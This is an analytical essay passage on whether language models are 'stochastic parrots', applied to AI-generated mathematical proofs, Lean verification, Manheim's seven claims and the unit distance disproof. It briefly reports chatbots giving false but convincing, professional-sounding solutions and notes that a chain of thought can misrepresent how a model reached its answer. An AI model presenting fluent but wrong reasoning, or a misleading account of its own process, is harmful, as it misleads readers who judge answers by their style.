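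A test designed around meaning would be better evidence on the parrot argument than another theorem would. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) reports such a test, using tasks that resemble invented languages, in which following an instruction conflicts with writing familiar text. To illustrate, an instruction might require every adjective to follow its noun, so that the right answer would be "the house red", although a model has seen "the red house" far more often. Across three families of rules, the models' answers shifted in the direction predicted by the instructions' meaning. Each rule was clearly followed by at least one model, though familiar patterns still had a strong influence. The researchers conclude that superficial statistics can't explain the results, even for models that have had only pretraining, but they don't claim that models understand as people do.

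This is good evidence against the idea that models only reproduce familiar sequences of words. It is weaker evidence against Bender and Koller, who define meaning as a relation to something outside language. A rule about where adjectives go concerns word order, so a learner could follow it without knowing what a house is.

The variety of the 10,000 theorems would matter more than their number to the objection from process. The pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the sixes has a method that works for only four fractions below 1 with two-digit numerators and denominators and no zeros: 16/64, 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98. A worthless method could therefore produce four right answers, but not thousands of right answers to varied fractions. Even with thousands, we still couldn't tell which sound method the pupil was using.

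Tanswell and Berg would still deny that the model's record was mathematical justification, though they allow that a proof from a more reliable model may one day count as non-mathematical evidence. Lean's acceptance of a proof is a separate reason to believe the theorem, and it would be as good a reason for the model's first proof as for its ten-thousandth.

A mathematician who wants to understand the theorems would now have 10,000 proofs to read. These would be very useful if they were clear, but if they were as hard to follow as the original Riemann proof, they would add to the backlog of proofs that mathematicians have yet to understand.

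### Fluent text and unreadable proofs

The parrot argument includes a warning that readers see meaning in fluent text even when the writer put none there. Mathematicians face a similar problem. In Live Science's *Proof by intimidation*, Tao said that AI is better at sounding right than at being right, and that its answers "will always look convincing". He pointed out that people who are bad at mathematics also tend to write it badly, emphasising the wrong things. An expert can often tell from the style that something is wrong, but a model's polished prose removes that clue.

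Tanswell and Berg call false but plausible output "bullshit", a philosopher's term for speech made without regard for the truth. They also cite a study in which chatbots' wrong solutions were often long, detailed and professional in tone.

A machine-checked proof can have the opposite fault of being valid but unpersuasive to read. Every step of the original Riemann proof was valid, but a reader judging it by its style would have found almost nothing persuasive in it. According to Physics World, Bessis worries that mathematicians lose the insights they usually get from a new proof when it passes Lean but people can't understand it.

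The two faults need different remedies. Readers should be slower to believe fluent prose, while a reader of a proof that has been checked but is unreadable already has good reason to believe the theorem and needs someone to explain it. Warning this reader not to imagine a mind behind the text would not help.

People can trust a correct formal proof that no one can read, because Lean's kernel checks every step regardless of style. Ordinary language has no comparable check. To verify GPT-3's career history of the mercenary leader, someone would have to find records, decide which to trust and compare them with the text. No program can settle such questions by fixed rules, so readers often judge the text by whether it sounds well informed. Computer code falls in between, because unit tests can catch errors but usually try only some of the possible inputs.

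People still have to read the theorem's statement, and the warning about stochastic parrots does apply to that step. If a trivial theorem is named `riemann_hypothesis`, any deeper meaning comes from the reader, just as A supplied the meaning of the octopus's messages.

### Manheim's seven claims

One problem with the phrase "stochastic parrot" is that people use it for several claims at once. In *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, David Manheim separates seven of them and judges whether each is dead, ill or impossible to kill. The last column below adds whether mathematical results bear on the claim.

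| Manheim's name | Claim about language models | Manheim's verdict | Do mathematical results bear on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markovian | They only record which tokens tend to follow which | Dead | Yes |
| Optimization-artifact | Their skill is brittle pattern-matching that will collapse on unfamiliar problems | Ill or dead | Yes |
| Unreasoning | They have the wrong kind of internal process for reasoning | Ill or dead | Indirectly |
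| Frozen | They can't really update their beliefs, because their weights are fixed after training | Dead | A little |
| Teleological | They have no real goals | Ill | A little |
| Social normative | They can't answer for what they assert, so they don't take part in giving reasons | Caged and unkillable | No |
| Spiritual | They lack something that no computation can supply, such as a soul | Unkillable | No |

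The Markovian claim can't explain the proofs. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a table that predicted each token from the previous five would need 50,000⁵ rows, or about 3 × 10²³, nearly all of them blank. Even then, on line 20 of a proof, it couldn't use an assumption made on line 1. Any model that reads a limited amount of text is technically a Markov chain whose state is everything it can currently read, but that is true however well the model uses the text, so it sets no useful limit on what the model can prove.

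New theorems are most directly relevant to the claim that models are brittle, meaning that they break down on unfamiliar problems. Manheim cites contest and research mathematics as reasons to think this claim is failing. Models still fail to solve most hard open problems, but they have often succeeded on unfamiliar problems.

Proofs reveal less about the internal process. Manheim places Gary Marcus mainly among the critics concerned with that process, because Marcus holds that reasoning requires explicitly manipulating symbols using variables and rules. A model paired with Lean arguably meets that requirement as a system, since Lean works this way, but that doesn't show that the network itself does. Manheim credits Marcus with making a claim that evidence could refute. If a critic insists on a special process but can't say what would reveal it, Manheim thinks the claim becomes as irrefutable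 as the spiritual one.

A model that abandons a false lemma after an error message has changed its approach, even though its weights stay the same. A critic may reply that this isn't real learning. A finished proof can't settle the matter, because a mathematician who forgot each day's work overnight could still prove a theorem in a single day. Similarly, agents that work on a proof for days behave as if they had a goal, but a critic can say that the goal belongs to the people who launched them.

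The social claim concerns whether a model can take responsibility, so no theorem could refute it. Manheim calls the claim perhaps the most philosophically sophisticated of the seven. He argues that it would show only that models can't occupy the social role of a reasoner, and that society partly decides whether to give them that role. He thinks serious critics don't hold the spiritual claim.

One commenter broadly accepted Manheim's division but disagreed on three points. The commenter denied that the 2021 paper treats models as Markov chains, since it describes "big steps" from older word-counting models to transformers. The commenter also said the list leaves out grounding, the connection between words and things such as coconuts and bears. Finally, the commenter said that before sorting the claims, one should ask whether each describes what models can do or defines what counts as language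 use, because no performance can refute someone who defines language use as something only people do.

The omission of grounding is the most serious of these points, because the argument began with it. Manheim mentions grounding in a footnote and under other headings, but Bender and Koller's octopus argument needs its own row. Mathematical results would bear only weakly on grounding, because a proof about prime numbers can be valid whether or not its author could recognise a coconut.

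Manheim also borrows the term "conflationary alliance" from Andrew Critch, for a group whose members appear to agree because they use one vague phrase in different senses. A critic who has lost the argument about one sense of "stochastic parrot" can switch to another without saying so, perhaps without noticing. The claim that "AI doesn't do mathematics" can likewise unite people who think models only retrieve old proofs with people who think models reason well but explain badly. Defenders of AI can make a similar mistake when they answer a complaint about human understanding by pointing to another theorem.

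### Accepting one argument without the others

In the Scientific American article *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*, a mathematician describes a language model as "just predicting what text will come next". The writer would never trust a model's proof without being able to verify it, but welcomes proof assistants as an automatic way to find out which proofs to trust. These views are consistent because a program that does no prediction can check a proof that a text predictor produced.

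*In defense of stochastic parrots*, a February 2026 essay by a former parrot owner, makes a broader case for separating the description from the judgement. The essayist considers the metaphor nearly perfect and insists that models are useful to millions. The essay's objection to AI in schools depends on that usefulness, because students use models to avoid the effort that would help them learn. Salvaggio similarly writes in *on flocks* that expert criticism of AI never depended on the models being useless. He accepts the parrot description, with the small reservation that models do refer to meaning under some definitions of "meaning" in media studies.

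People can also think the models are very capable and still find their results unsatisfying. Collas accepts that machines now produce what he calls the "countable part" of mathematics. In *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, Weatherall and Wolfson say they are impressed by AI's recent progress. All three still hold that mathematics aims at human understanding, and that view doesn't require models to be bad at reasoning. Weatherall and Wolfson would be dissatisfied even with a model that reasoned flawlessly, if it reasoned about structures that interest nobody.

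### Where the disputes meet

Critics who make the parrot argument and critics who object to the process agree that models imitate, but the first group thinks models lack understanding and the second thinks they lack a sound method of reasoning. Either can be present without the other. A pocket calculator adds by a sound method without knowing what numbers are, while a student who copies out a proof may understand every word of it without having done any reasoning. Some experiments are relevant to both arguments, however. If a model's performance drops sharply when researchers rename the objects in a puzzle, that suggests both that it relied on familiar wording and that it had no general method.

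Tanswell and Berg bring the two disputes closest together. They quote the 2021 definition of a stochastic parrot and add that training draws on the syntax of texts, not on their meaning or truth. They also suspect that models may sometimes do well in exams by regurgitating answers, and say they would be less impressed by an Olympiad medallist who had been given the answers beforehand. But they report that Timothy Gowers found GPT-4 answering some questions that were probably not in its training data, in a way that seemed to go beyond parroting.

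The critics' rule-following argument is different because it doesn't depend on models staying unreliable. Someone who thinks that models understand language could still accept it, since a creature that understood its own words might use "plus" in a slightly different sense from ours. It's also possible to accept the parrot argument but reject this one because Lean checks the proof.

The two disputes also overlap on intention. Manheim's teleological claim resembles the argument, based on Hamami and Morris's work, that a model has no plan for its written proof to convey. The third overlap between the disputes is responsibility. Bender asks who answers for what a model produces, and the Leiden Declaration reserves responsibility for people. Both can be right about responsibility whether or not the model understood or reasoned.

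### Four answers to the unit distance proof

The disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture is a useful case because experts have read the whole argument. Someone applying the parrot argument could say that OpenAI's model put together phrases from number theory and that mathematicians supplied the meaning. Accounts differ on how much they had to supply. Marcus, in *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest headlines*, called the result "clearly impressive" but shared an account by the computer scientist Cal Newport in which mathematicians found the counterexample in a long transcript, extracted the key parts and rewrote them. Alon and colleagues credit the mathematics of the original proof to the model and only the polishing of its prose to people. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), OpenAI and the mathematicians present the proof as AI-generated, Marcus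 calls it AI-assisted, and it is hard to decide between the two descriptions.

The mathematicians' account deserves more weight because they studied the proof in detail. Thomas Bloom calls the original AI proof "completely valid", and Daniel Litt quickly convinced himself that it was correct. The proof's argument was in the text, whether or not the model meant anything by it, whereas the octopus's "Cool idea, great job!" worked only because A was willing to read something into it.

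Bloom's explanation of why people had missed the counterexample helps the objection from process. A mathematician would have had to spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove a conjecture that Erdős believed, persist with other number systems and know the relevant theory, and few people were likely to do all four. Bloom credits the model with superhuman patience and a vast knowledge of techniques, which a critic could call persistent retrieval.

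But the model also had to fit the techniques together. Alon and colleagues quote a passage from its chain of thought about whether very complicated number systems might be "a source of possible counterexamples." The passage concludes, "Number fields deserve a closer look." It gives a sensible reason for trying the approach that worked, although a chain of thought can misrepresent how a model reached its answer.

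The clumsier parts of the proof may be better evidence. The simplified version gets enough choices by using high powers of the factors of a single prime. The model used each factor only once, so it needed many primes. Roughly speaking, t primes multiply the number of choices by 2ᵗ for each unit of the system's size. The losses grow like a power of

e^(cℓ log ℓ),

where ℓ is the number of primes used to build the system and c is a constant. The model's argument works because t can grow like ℓ², which eventually exceeds any multiple of ℓ log ℓ. Alon and colleagues call this route unnecessarily subtle. It looks more like an argument that someone has worked out than a polished one that someone has copied, though it can't prove that the model reasoned.

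The objection from justification has the least force here, because Tanswell and Berg accept that a proof is good enough if people can check it, and experts have checked this one. A reader who follows the experts' shorter version doesn't need to trust OpenAI, the model or even Lean.

People who value human understanding can approve of the result too. Weatherall and Wolfson value computers' help when mathematicians have posed the question and can read the proof and learn from it. Erdős posed this question and later offered $500 for an answer either way. Bloom's "moderated yes" suggests that people learned something from the proof, if less than they had hoped. Litt called the proof the first autonomous AI result that he found exciting in itself, not only as a sign of what might come next.

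Gowers's first reaction shows what some mathematicians had hoped or feared AI would do. He misheard the news and thought the model had proved the conjecture, and a proof seemed to require a major new idea. He spent an evening adjusting his view of the world, and was relieved to learn the next morning that the model had instead found a counterexample.

If the same disproof had been a million lines of unexplained Lean, a critic who doubts that models understand or reason could have made much the same argument. But Bloom couldn't have said what the disproof taught people about geometry until someone had worked out the idea behind it.
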